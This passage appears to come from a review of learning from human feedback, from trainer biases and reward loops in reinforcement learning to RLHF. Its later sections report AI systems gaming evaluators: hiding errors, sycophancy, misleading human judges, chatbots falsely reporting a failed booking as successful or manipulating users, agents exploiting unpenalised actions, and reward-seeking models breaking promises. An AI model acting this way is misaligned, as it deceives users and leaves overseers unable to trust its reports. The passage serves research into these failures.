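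Harnack and colleagues trained simulated NAO and KUKA robot arms with two to seven moving joints to reach targets. They used eleven feedback frequencies from 0 to 0.99, with 20 agents for each. When the teacher reported a mistake, the agent undid the move and tried another. They then tested the agents without a teacher. The table shows the change in failure rate, in percentage points, compared with agents that had no feedback, so negative numbers are improvements.

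| Arm | Best frequency early in training | Change at that frequency | Change at L = 0.99, early | Change at L = 0.99, best result in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAO, 2 joints | 0.5 | −10 | −6 | −4 |
| NAO, 4 joints | 0.9 | −48 | −40 | +3 |
| KUKA, 2 joints | 0.2 | −6 | +7 | −4 |
| KUKA, 4 joints | 0.6 | −29 | +23 | +2 |
| KUKA, 7 joints | 0.2 | −32 | +21 | −2 |

The best early frequency ranged from 0.2 to 0.9, and almost constant feedback seriously harmed early learning in all three KUKA tasks. With the seven-joint arm, the harm grew before it disappeared. When the fastest group had reached a failure rate of 10%, agents at L = 0.99 were failing 81 percentage points more often than agents without feedback, but by the end they were doing slightly better than the agents without feedback. Two researchers who stopped training at different times could therefore reach opposite conclusions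 about the same teacher, which may explain some of the disagreement in earlier work.

The researchers did not vary the teacher's accuracy, so these effects come from the frequency of advice. They suspect that constant correction makes the task too easy. The agent rarely experiences the results of bad moves during training, then has to manage without corrections in the test.

To measure this, they took untrained agents and divided their failure rate with feedback by their failure rate without it. The most helpful early feedback frequencies gave a ratio between about 0.78 and 0.95, so feedback made the task only slightly easier. Frequencies that lowered the ratio much further tended to do harm. A designer could use this test to choose a starting frequency before training begins, but the researchers derived the range from the same five tasks and have not yet tried it on new ones.

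They also tried changing the frequency during training. With the two-joint KUKA arm, they gave no feedback at first, then raised L to 0.5 at the 14th pass through the training examples and to 0.99 at the 18th. Each change briefly made performance worse, but over all of training these agents did better than those with a fixed frequency. This schedule is the opposite of the fading advice described earlier, and it suited an arm for which frequent early feedback was harmful. For the four-joint NAO arm, frequent feedback helped most at the start and did slight harm at the end, so it would need feedback that becomes less frequent during training.

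## How human teachers depart from the ideal

Advise and majority voting rely on errors being random, but studies of real trainers show that many human errors follow patterns. These errors often arise because people use rewards to express something the learning algorithm cannot represent.

### Rewards for what the agent should do next

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to teach a virtual robot called Sophie to bake a cake in a video-game kitchen. Sophie had to mix flour and eggs in a bowl, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. The kitchen had about 10,000 states, and Sophie learned by Q-learning with α = 0.3 and γ = 0.75. Trainers could use the mouse to send a reward between −1 and 1 at any time. They could also attach a reward to an object by clicking on it. The algorithm did not use the object, but the clicks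 showed the researchers what people were commenting on.

Trainers were told that rewards were feedback and that they could not tell Sophie what to do, but many tried to. Feedback about an object should concern the last one Sophie used, yet 8 trainers gave fewer than half of their object rewards to that object. A clearer sign is that 15 of the 18 trainers rewarded the empty bowl or tray while it sat on the shelf. Leaving it there is not a step in baking a cake, so the reward could only mean "use this next".

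Q-learning credits these rewards to whatever Sophie has just done. Suppose she puts the eggs back on the shelf by mistake, and her trainer, who wants her to pick up the bowl next, gives the bowl a reward of 1. This makes the value of putting the eggs back 0.3 higher than it would have been without the reward. An agent designed for random errors relies on later feedback to correct this. But if the trainer wants the bowl next every time Sophie gets to this point, each repetition reinforces the mistake. Seventeen of the 18 people still taught Sophie the task, but the experiment doesn't show how much longer training took because of the misplaced rewards.

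Trainers also changed their habits during training. They averaged 0.77 rewards per action, and this rate rose over the first three quarters of training, whereas feedback declined in the studies described earlier. Thomaz and colleagues think people gave more feedback once they saw that it was working. Many stopped using object rewards after noticing that these rewards had no special effect. The same reward could therefore mean different things early and late in a session.

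### More praise than punishment

On average, 69.8% of the rewards Sophie received were positive. Most people already favoured praise in the first quarter of training, when she was still performing badly, so her improvement doesn't explain this. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, found the same tendency in the records of 46 people who had trained agents to play Tetris or drive the Mountain Car. Forty-five had given more praise than punishment in total, and one had given equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers gave more praise even though their agents could not clear ten lines a game.

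Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people may treat the robot as a pupil who needs encouragement, and that they may also give up on punishment because the robot shows no immediate reaction to it. Some trainers said in interviews that they thought Sophie would learn better from praise.

This bias can mislead an agent even when its estimate of the trainer's overall accuracy is correct. Suppose a generous trainer says "right" after 95% of good actions and 55% of bad ones. If half of the agent's actions are good, 70% of her labels are accurate. The basic Advise rule with C = 0.7 treats her as equally accurate on good and bad actions, so a bad action should collect more "wrong" labels than "right" ones. Instead, the surplus of "right" labels grows by 0.1 per label on average. After 40 labels the surplus is about 4, and the rule gives a 97% probability that the bad action is good.

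Comparing actions with each other would avoid this mistake, because the surplus for a good action grows nine times as fast. The version of Advise that assumes only one good action per state makes this comparison, but it can still fail if the agent has rarely tried the good action.

### How praise can make a loop worth more than the goal

Praise can cause a worse problem if the agent treats it as reward to maximise, even when all the feedback is accurate. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) uses a dog-training task designed to study this problem. The dog starts at the bottom left of a three-by-three grid of tiles, and there is a house at the top right. A path runs up the left side and along the top. The other four tiles are a garden, which the dog must avoid.

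Suppose the owner praises each correct step (+0.5), scolds each wrong one (−0.5) and gives a treat (+1) when the dog enters the house, which ends the episode. From the path tile next to the house, the dog can go in and earn 1. It can also step down into the garden (−0.5), left onto the path (+0.5), up (+0.5) and right (+0.5), back to where it started. This lap earns 1, and the dog can still go in afterwards. One lap before the treat brings the total to 2, and a hundred laps bring it to 101. A bigger treat doesn't help, because the dog can always collect another lap's reward first.

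Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem. It resembles the case of the bicycle agent that rode in circles, except that a person supplies the extra reward by praising the right steps. The owner's labels have an accuracy of 1, so an agent that checked only for wrong feedback would find nothing to correct.

The loop is worth less if the agent discounts future reward heavily. The first step of the lap costs 0.5, and the praise comes later. At discount factor γ, circling forever is worth:

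0.5(−1 + γ + γ² + γ³) / (1 − γ⁴)

| Discount factor (γ) | Value of circling forever | Value of entering the house |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 24.6 | 1 |
| 1 | unlimited | 1 |

In this example, the dog goes into the house if γ is below about 0.83. TAMER agents in effect use γ = 0, since they choose the next action based only on the feedback predicted for it.

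In the first of two experiments on discounting, Knox and Stone took reward models that 19 people had trained with TAMER in Mountain Car and had new agents maximise the predicted rewards. With γ = 1, the agents ended up with the worst possible score under all 19 models, and with γ = 0.99 under 18. Many did well at first, then got rapidly worse. The researchers watched agents trained on five of the models at γ = 1, and every one was going round in circles. Under every model, agents collected more predicted reward with γ = 1 than with γ = 0, but performed far worse at the task. Their later paper, *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2014), describes this as a gap between the agent's learning objective and the trainer's task objective.

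The 19 trainers had taught agents that respond only to immediate feedback, and they might have trained a far-sighted agent differently. In the second experiment, 42 people therefore each trained an agent that used one of five discount factors (γ) during training. The agent had to reach a goal 19 steps away in a grid of 30 states. Success fell steadily as γ rose. Agents reached the goal all five times significantly more often with γ = 0 than with γ = 0.9 or 1, but the difference between 0 and 0.7 was not significant.

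Some trainers adapted by punishing more. One, whose agent used γ = 0.9, wrote that only the punishment key seemed to work. Even so, 35 of the 42 reward models contained at least one loop with a positive total reward. Half of the trainers who punished more than they praised still created such a loop.

### What heavy discounting costs

A far-sighted agent can learn from a trainer who rewards only the goal. If the dog's owner gave a treat at the door and a small penalty for each step, a dog with γ = 1 could work out the shortest route itself and look for another if that one were blocked. With γ = 0, the dog would learn from the treat only to take the last step. The owner would have to give feedback all along the path, and the dog could not find a better route than the one she has in mind.

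Earlier researchers had mostly chosen a γ between 0.7 and 0.9 for human reward. One project used 0.99, but its agent took a step every 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second ahead counted for only 13% of its full value, which is still heavy discounting on a human timescale.

Knox and Stone, in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, were able to use a high discount factor by returning the agent to the start when it reached the goal, without ending the episode. Reaching the goal then no longer cut off the agent's reward. In the dog example, the lap earns an average of 0.25 per step, while walking the whole path earns 2.5 in four steps, or about 0.63 per step, so the dog does better by finishing and starting again.

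Agents trained this way learned the grid task well with γ = 0.99. Knox and Stone also found evidence that high discount factors helped agents learn where the goal was, not only a sequence of steps, which helps them cope with changes. But the grid was small enough for the agent to update the value of every state about 40 times per step. In larger tasks, agents usually update nearby states more often than distant ones. When Knox and Stone made the grid agent do the same, the trainers' preference for praise caused problems again.

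### Reward as a message

People might create these loops because they overlook them, or because they never intended their rewards to be maximised. Ho and colleagues tested this by having 39 people respond to single moves by 24 different dogs. The trainers used a slider that ran from an electric shock (−1) through scolding, no response and praise to treats (+1).

The researchers then added up the responses along a six-step loop that follows the path, cuts through the garden and returns to the start. The total averaged +1.20 and was positive for 36 of the 39 people. A reward-maximising dog would therefore have kept circling. Only one person's feedback pattern would have suited such a dog.

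*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, a longer report on the same experiment by Ho, Cushman and colleagues, also reports that 35 of the 39 people said a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing at all. Most people therefore understood that the dog would like the loop's rewards, but they still gave feedback that created the loop. This fits the idea that they were telling the dog which steps were correct and expected it to understand.

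Ho and colleagues tested whether the slider's wording mattered by making all the responses physical, such as a shock or a biscuit, in one version and verbal in the other. In the physical version, 36 of 40 people created loops, as did 35 of 40 in the verbal one. In *Punishment*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues found a similar attitude to punishment. People expected a punishment that carries a message but no cost to the recipient to work as well as one that imposes a cost.

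An agent can be designed to treat feedback as a message. For each policy π the trainer might have in mind, Ho and colleagues' action-signalling learner asks how likely she would be to give the feedback she gave:

P(π | history) ∝ P(π) × P(feedback 1 | π) × P(feedback 2 | π) × …

The agent treats praise for following the path as evidence for policies that follow it. Repeated laps give the agent no added reason to circle, because it isn't trying to accumulate praise. Advise and SABL use the same kind of reasoning.

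This learner can still misinterpret feedback. When Ho and colleagues grouped the 39 people by their feedback, 15 followed the expected pattern of praising correct steps and punishing wrong ones. Another 16 responded mainly to the kind of tile the dog had stepped on, praising it for walking on the path even if it was heading away from the house. Eleven of these 16 had mentioned the house when describing the task beforehand, so most knew where the dog was supposed to go. They may have wanted to teach it to stay on the path first, or expected it to apply what it learned on one path tile to the others.

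If an agent treats the trainer's praise as approval of each step, it will learn that walking away from the house is correct. More feedback strengthens this error, because the trainer praises the same step every time. To correct it, the agent would need to allow for the possibility that the trainer is judging the tile rather than the direction of the step.

### Feedback that depends on the agent's current behaviour

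TAMER, SABL and Advise all assume that a trainer judges an action the same way throughout training, apart from random errors. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested this with online workers who trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile quickly without crossing green ones. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green tiles, an "alright" dog avoided them but took a detour, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route.

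The researchers told the workers which kind of dog they had, and the dog behaved accordingly for two episodes. In the third episode, every dog took the "alright" route. Any difference in how workers responded to its first step, on a scale from −50 to 50, must therefore have come from what they had already seen or heard about the dog.

| Earlier behaviour | Mean feedback on the same step | Median |
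|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to praise the detour when it was an improvement and punish it otherwise. The feedback for the "bad" dog differed significantly from the feedback for the other two dogs, but there was no significant difference between those two.

Advise would do badly with a trainer whose standards rise as the agent improves. Suppose she approves of a detour six times while the agent is a beginner, then disapproves six times once it has found the shorter route. The labels cancel, leaving the probability that the detour is correct at 0.5. Yet the trainer has been clear about what she wants, and her latest labels are the best evidence of it. An agent that responded to the conflicting labels by lowering its estimate of her accuracy would also give her labels less weight everywhere else.

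Praise also fades as behaviour improves. Ho and colleagues had 37 people train a single dog whose performance improved on a fixed schedule, regardless of their feedback. Their ratings of the dog's ability closely tracked its true ability (average correlation 0.95), and they praised correct steps less as it improved. On the last day, when the dog walked the six-step loop, their feedback still totalled +0.67 on average. In a second version, 41 people first saw seven days of perfect performance. The average total then fell to +0.19, not significantly different from zero, but people still praised the correct steps along the way.

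### How COACH uses changing feedback

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that feedback of this kind resembles a quantity called the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour in the same state:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the average of the action values in state s, weighted by how often the agent chooses each action.

Suppose three actions are worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. If the agent nearly always takes the worst, V is about 0.2 and the middle action has an advantage of +0.3, so it deserves praise. Once the agent nearly always takes the best, V is about 0.8 and the middle action's advantage is −0.3. The middle action is now worse than what the agent usually does, even though the trainer's standards haven't changed.

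The advantage also shrinks as the agent learns. If the agent takes the best action with probability p and the worst otherwise, the best action's advantage is 0.6(1 − p). This is 0.6 when the agent never chooses the best action, 0.3 when it does so half the time, 0.06 at 90%, and zero when it always does. A trainer who praises the action less over time may therefore still approve of it just as much.

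Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), treats the trainer's feedback f as an estimate of the advantage. It adjusts the numbers θ that define the agent's policy π as follows:

Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

The gradient ∇π(s, a) is the direction of change in θ that most increases the probability of the action. Praise moves θ in that direction, punishment moves it the other way, and silence leaves it unchanged. Dividing by the action's current probability keeps the agent from reinforcing an action more just because it chooses that action more often. If feedback equals the advantage, the policy converges to a local optimum, which no small change would improve.

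TAMER responds differently to fading praise because it learns to predict the size of each reward, and this can make it abandon a correct behavior. MacGlashan and colleagues showed this on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. They trained it with many rapid rewards to stay still when it saw a ball, then to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. With both objects present, it correctly stayed still, but after they gave it a single reward for staying, it drove forward.

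To see why, suppose the robot predicts a reward of 5 for staying and 3 for driving forward. If the trainer praises it for staying with a reward of 1, its estimate for staying falls because the reward is lower than predicted. If that estimate drops below 3, the robot starts driving despite the praise. With COACH, any praise for staying makes the robot more likely to stay.

COACH learned all five behaviours the team tried on the robot, each in less than two minutes. TAMER learned the three simpler ones but failed at the two that the trainer taught by combining earlier lessons. One of the researchers did all the training and deliberately used strategies suited to COACH, so the comparison doesn't show how well either method would work with untrained people.

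Human feedback also doesn't match the advantage exactly. For the dog that had always taken the "alright" route, taking it again was no better or worse than usual, so the advantage was about zero. People still gave that action −18.3 on average. In the experiments by Ho and colleagues, people kept praising steps that the dog had already mastered. Continued praise for a correct action does little harm under COACH, but a trainer who praises bad actions will make those more likely too.

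### Judging actions compared with suggesting them

Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2022), in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, compared two kinds of advice in Mountain Car. Ten university students judged the car's last action as right or wrong, and ten others told it to accelerate left or right. None had experience with machine learning, but the researchers explained the best strategy to everyone beforehand. Each person had half a second per step to press a key and could stop whenever they liked.

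This is the driving trial mentioned earlier, and the percentages below come from *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning*.

| Measure | Evaluative feedback | Action advice |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of advice | 48% | 95% |
| Share of steps with advice | 27% | 47% |
| Number of steps with advice, relative to evaluative feedback | 1 | more than 2 |

The two groups differed significantly in accuracy (p < 0.001) and in the number of steps advised (p = 0.04), but not, by the usual standard, in the share of steps advised (p = 0.11). Bignold and colleagues conclude that people giving action advice were willing to help for longer. These people also felt more confident that their advice was accurate and that the car followed it. In both groups, most people were content with how much time they had spent.

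An accuracy of 48% is surprisingly low for people who had just heard the solution. The researchers attribute it mainly to delay. An untrained car chooses its actions almost at random, so a late "wrong" is applied to a different action from the one the person meant. Delay matters less when people suggest an action, such as accelerating left, because the best action rarely changes from one step to the next and the suggestion usually still applies.

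The preference for praise probably contributed too. On average, 66% of the judgements were positive. If people had praised that share of the car's actions at random and criticised the rest, they would have been right 45% of the time if the car chose the best of its three actions a third of the time, and 50% if it did so half the time. The labels, as the agent received them, may therefore have carried almost no information.

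Mistakes in action advice were also systematic. They clustered in the middle of the range of states, where the best direction changes and a late suggestion is wrong. An agent that assumed 95% accuracy everywhere would trust advice in those states too much.

These figures come from one simple task with only ten people per group, so they may not apply elsewhere. Mountain Car suits action advice unusually well because people chose between two directions and could follow a simple rule. Suggesting the right action could be much harder in a task with dozens of possible actions.

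### Feedback that arrives late

People typically give feedback 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event it refers to, according to MacGlashan and colleagues. The TurtleBot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so by then it had taken another 6 to 24 actions. An agent that credits feedback to its latest action will repeatedly credit the wrong one whenever one action regularly follows another. For example, if a robot always brakes just after a good turn, the agent will credit braking with the praise for the turn.

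TAMER handles delayed feedback by dividing each reward among recent actions, giving more to those that fall within a person's likely reaction time. The version of COACH used on the robot applied feedback to the robot's action six steps earlier, about 0.2 seconds before. It also kept a fading record of past actions, called an eligibility trace, so earlier actions received some of the credit. For ordinary praise and punishment, an action's share halved about every half second. For a special reward of +4, it took nearly four minutes to halve, which let the trainer reward a whole sequence at once.

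These corrections work only if the designer can estimate the delay well. A trainer who needs longer to judge a difficult situation will respond late in the states where the agent most needs help.

### What trainers understand

People who know the rules of a task may still give unhelpful feedback. Students in Bignold and colleagues' trial rated their understanding of Mountain Car higher after training the agent than before, even though they had been told the best strategy at the start. Early feedback may therefore contain more misunderstandings than later feedback, and an agent that weights both equally will keep the early mistakes for longer.

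Trainers also need to understand what the agent has learned. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) points out that researchers have studied how agents learn from feedback more than whether users can tell if their feedback improved a policy. A person who can't tell may keep correcting a problem the agent has already solved.

Changing how people give feedback may improve what the agent learns. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten people with experience of reinforcement learning spent 21 minutes with each of two interfaces. With one, they compared the agent's attempts in pairs, and with the other, they explored and compared whole groups of attempts. The group interface produced the better policy in seven of the ten sessions. If the interfaces were equally good, a result at least that favourable to the group interface would occur by chance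 about 17% of the time, and the researchers don't claim statistical significance.

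## When the agent learns to win approval instead of doing the task

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand to grasp objects by having people judge videos of its behaviour. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and its target, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the team solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

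The hand learned from people's comparisons between pairs of clips. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used this method to train agents with feedback on less than 1% of their interactions with the task. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 judgements, which took a person less than an hour, while the robot practised for about 70 hours. Because so few judgements guided so much practice, any mistake that people made consistently could affect all of the training.

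The robot hand illustrates a more general argument about learning from an evaluator's judgements:

1. Some outcomes look good to the evaluator, although she would reject them if she knew everything that had happened.
2. Training rewards outcomes according to how they look to her.
3. The agent produces some of these misleading outcomes during training.
4. They earn more reward than the agent's other attempts.
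5. More judgements of the same kind contain the same mistake.

If all five premises are true, training makes the misleading outcomes more common, and more feedback doesn't stop it. People misjudge these outcomes, so even a perfect model of their judgements would reward them. This differs from reward-model over-optimisation, in which the model overrates answers that people would have judged correctly.

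### Judging from part of the picture

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what happens when an evaluator sees only part of what an agent does. Let s be everything that happened in one attempt, G(s) the total reward it deserves, and o what the evaluator observed. She can't be sure what happened, so she gives each possible course of events s′ a probability B(s′ | o). To her, the attempt looks as though it is worth:

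G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) × G(s′)

The sum covers every course of events the evaluator considers possible. Ordinary training on her comparisons favours the policy with the highest average G_obs, which may not have the highest average G. Lang and colleagues derive this for unlimited comparisons, so collecting more comparisons cannot solve the problem. Her error is systematic because, with the same view and beliefs, she misjudges the same outcome every time.

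In one of their examples, an agent installs graphics drivers and then tries to install a package called CUDA, while the evaluator reads a log. A failed CUDA installation shows up in the log as an error unless the agent used a command that suppresses error messages. A log that doesn't mention CUDA could therefore mean that the agent stopped after installing the drivers or that it hid a failure.

Suppose a failed installation is 5 points worse than stopping, and hiding the failure costs another r points. If the evaluator thinks a silent log conceals a failure with probability p, it looks worth −p(5 + r) to her, while a visible error looks worth −5. Hiding the error therefore looks better whenever:

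p < 5 / (5 + r)

With r = 1, the agent learns to hide errors unless the evaluator is at least 83% sure that a log showing no errors has had one left out. If she minds concealment much more, with r = 20, the agent learns not to hide errors even when she is only 20% sure. Simulated agents changed their behaviour at exactly the thresholds calculated from this formula.

Too much suspicion causes a different problem by making the agent attempt work that will probably fail. Suppose CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing correctly, so the agent should stop after installing the drivers. With r = 1 and p = 0.9, stopping looks worth −5.4, which is worse than a visible failure. The agent therefore tries to install CUDA, because stopping would look like concealment.

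Lang and colleagues call the hidden error "deceptive inflation" and the needless attempt "overjustification". They prove that if the evaluator's limited view leads training to choose a worse policy over the best one, the chosen policy must involve at least one of the two. The gap between how good a policy looks and how good it is equals its average overestimate minus its average underestimate. The chosen policy looks better than the best one but is worse, so its gap is larger. It must therefore have a higher average overestimate, a lower average underestimate, or both.

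The proof assumes that the evaluator judges a given log the same way even when the agent's policy changes. If she knew exactly how often the agent hid errors, her estimates would be right on average and the problem would disappear, but she would then already know the policy she was trying to judge.

### Whether training finds the blind spot

Training can increase a misleading behaviour only if the agent sometimes produces it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, studied this for language models that agree with a user's false belief. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, and sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear.) If a model originally gives answer y with probability π₀(y), ideal training with a KL penalty changes that probability to:

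π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(βr(y))

Here r(y) is the reward for the answer and β sets how strongly training favours high rewards. The table shows how often a model would agree with a false belief if agreeing earned one point more, or one point less, than correcting it.

| Strength of training (β) | Starts at 20%, agreeing earns more | Starts at 0.1%, agreeing earns more | Starts at 20%, agreeing earns less |
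|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.1% | 20% |
| 1 | 40% | 0.3% | 8% |
| 2 | 65% | 0.7% | 3% |
| 3 | 83% | 2% | 1% |

A rare behaviour grows slowly at first, but repeated training can still make it common, unless its probability starts at zero. If the model in the third column went through three rounds at β = 3, each starting from the result of the last, it would agree 2% of the time after the first round, 29% after the second and 89% after the third.

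Shapira and colleagues tested how often agreeing with a user scores higher than correcting them. They added a user's mistaken opinion or doubt to factual questions, instructed a language model to write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored the answers with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then had another model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on the prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less common on the others.

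Misleading outcomes therefore earned more reward on a large minority of these prompts, though not on most. People who compare answers might prefer those that agree with the user because they seem more supportive or because the people share the user's mistake. Like the proof about partial views, the theory assumes unlimited comparisons, so it predicts that collecting more judgements from the same population would not remove the bias.

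### Answers that persuade people

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) report the most direct test with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, then asked people to judge each model's output from before and after training. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage. Ten computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run on their own tests.

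For the passages, the researchers trained the model against two reward models. One imitated human judgements of similar answers, and the other was trained on people's general preferences between chatbots. For the programs, the reward depended only on passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study showed that the students usually relied on two or three simple tests. Training barely changed how often the answers were correct.

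| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong answers that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward model, people judged answers less accurately than chance. They used the full three minutes per answer both before and after the model's training, and the students spent slightly longer on programs written after training, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. The trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its faulty programs were harder to read and could pass every test a student wrote. When the researchers rewarded correctness directly instead, the answers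 became more accurate, and the wrong ones misled people far less often.

In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll disputed these findings in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the code had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the examples lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not receive the passage at all. The model being trained therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound correct.

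They repeated the training with the general reward model, but used a newer language model that reasoned before answering, and gave both models the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, compared with about 50% after training in the original experiment. When they shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model, the newer model learned little beyond guessing, although its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They tested only this setup and did not repeat the human study.

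Wen and colleagues replied in a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They said that truncation is common in practice and that they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because people with limited time can't check a long text either. Both sides accept that training can reward misleading answers, but they disagree about how realistic this experiment was.

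The critique weakens the passage results as evidence about ordinary training, but it is consistent with the argument. The model learned to persuade when neither it nor the reward model had the facts, and it learned to be accurate when both did. The programming result is harder to dismiss. Its reward copied a real habit of the evaluators, and the trained model learned to exploit it, although the rise in the evaluators' error rate only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). The critics found that the code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems, and they suspect that a limit on program length encouraged dense code, but they did not rerun that experiment.

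### Learning from users' ratings

Companies can also train on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which are free to collect. Users may be even less able than paid evaluators to tell whether an answer is right, and they have more reason to enjoy being agreed with. The model also learns about each user during the conversation, so it can adapt its behaviour to the person who will rate it.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with a safety-trained model and repeatedly trained chatbots on ratings from other language models. In one task, a chatbot had to make a booking with a tool that failed, and the user couldn't see the error. Users tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to report that the booking had succeeded or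 to talk the user out of the trip. In other tasks, chatbots learned to encourage drug use and to endorse extreme political opinions.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds, although the training method discovered new behaviour only by random sampling. Even when 2% of users in the therapy-like task rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from background details and gave the other 98% suitable advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed little or no change, because they didn't include the situations where the chatbot behaved badly.

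The researchers chose how the simulated users would respond and describe some of those responses as unrealistic. The experiment therefore shows what training can do when ratings are exploitable, but not how often real users give such ratings.

Two experiments with real users found milder problems. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), researchers trained a deployed chat assistant to earn more "Love" reactions and compared three versions on at least a million prompts each. Users left more of these reactions when training put more weight on predicted reactions, but the version with the most weight on them also started ending conversations unnecessarily.

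In 2026, the software company Cursor trained its coding agent, Composer, on live interactions with users. At first, the developers discarded examples in which the agent made an invalid request to a tool, such as a program for reading files. Cursor's *Real time RL for Composer* reports that the agent learned to make invalid requests on purpose when it was likely to fail, because it received no penalty for them. The developers fixed this by counting such requests as failures. The agent also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, since part of its reward depended on the edits it made.

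In both cases, Composer had found actions that received no judgement, so it didn't need to deceive anyone. This is the same weakness as treating a trainer's silence as a reward of zero. Live training lets developers see such behaviour in real use, but they can change the reward only if they recognise the behaviour as a problem.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A well-known case of a product learning to please its users is an update to GPT-4o, a model in OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, released over 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025) attributes this to too much focus on short-term feedback. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

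OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives more detail about the training. OpenAI used several reward signals, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed the model's memory and used fresher data. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

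This can happen even if the main signal stays the same. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 2 points higher than a flattering one, while users rate the flattering answer 3 points higher. If training gives the ratings 20% of the weight, the honest answer leads by 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1 point. At 50%, the flattering answer leads by half a point. Each signal might look useful on its own. A thumbs-down, for example, often means that something went wrong.

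OpenAI's tests before the release didn't catch the problem. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The company also tried the update with a small group of users, who seemed to like it. That test relied on measures such as ratings and usage, so it missed sycophancy for the same reason the new reward signal did. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive response from users.

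By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the sycophancy, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user tests looked good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers' impressions and long-term user satisfaction, and to let volunteers try some updates early.

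OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Several changes happened at once, and OpenAI published no experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings, so the case doesn't show how much they contributed. Still, it is evidence that such a model can pass a large company's tests when those tests measure approval.

### Agents that aim for the grader's approval

A trained agent may have learned only a particular trick, such as suppressing error messages, or it may have learned to work out what its evaluator rewards and do that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call the second behavior reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. A reward-seeking agent could exploit a blind spot it never encountered in training, so the premise that an agent must first stumble on the misleading outcome would matter less.

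Reward-seeking is hard to detect because an agent that seeks approval behaves like one that aims to do the task whenever the task earns approval. To separate the two, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a model on invented documents that gave them different beliefs about their grader, the automated process that scores their work. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty, and the other reversed these preferences. If the model seeks the grader's approval, the two copies should behave differently, each following the preferences of its own supposed grader.

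The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a task.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Difference |
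|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

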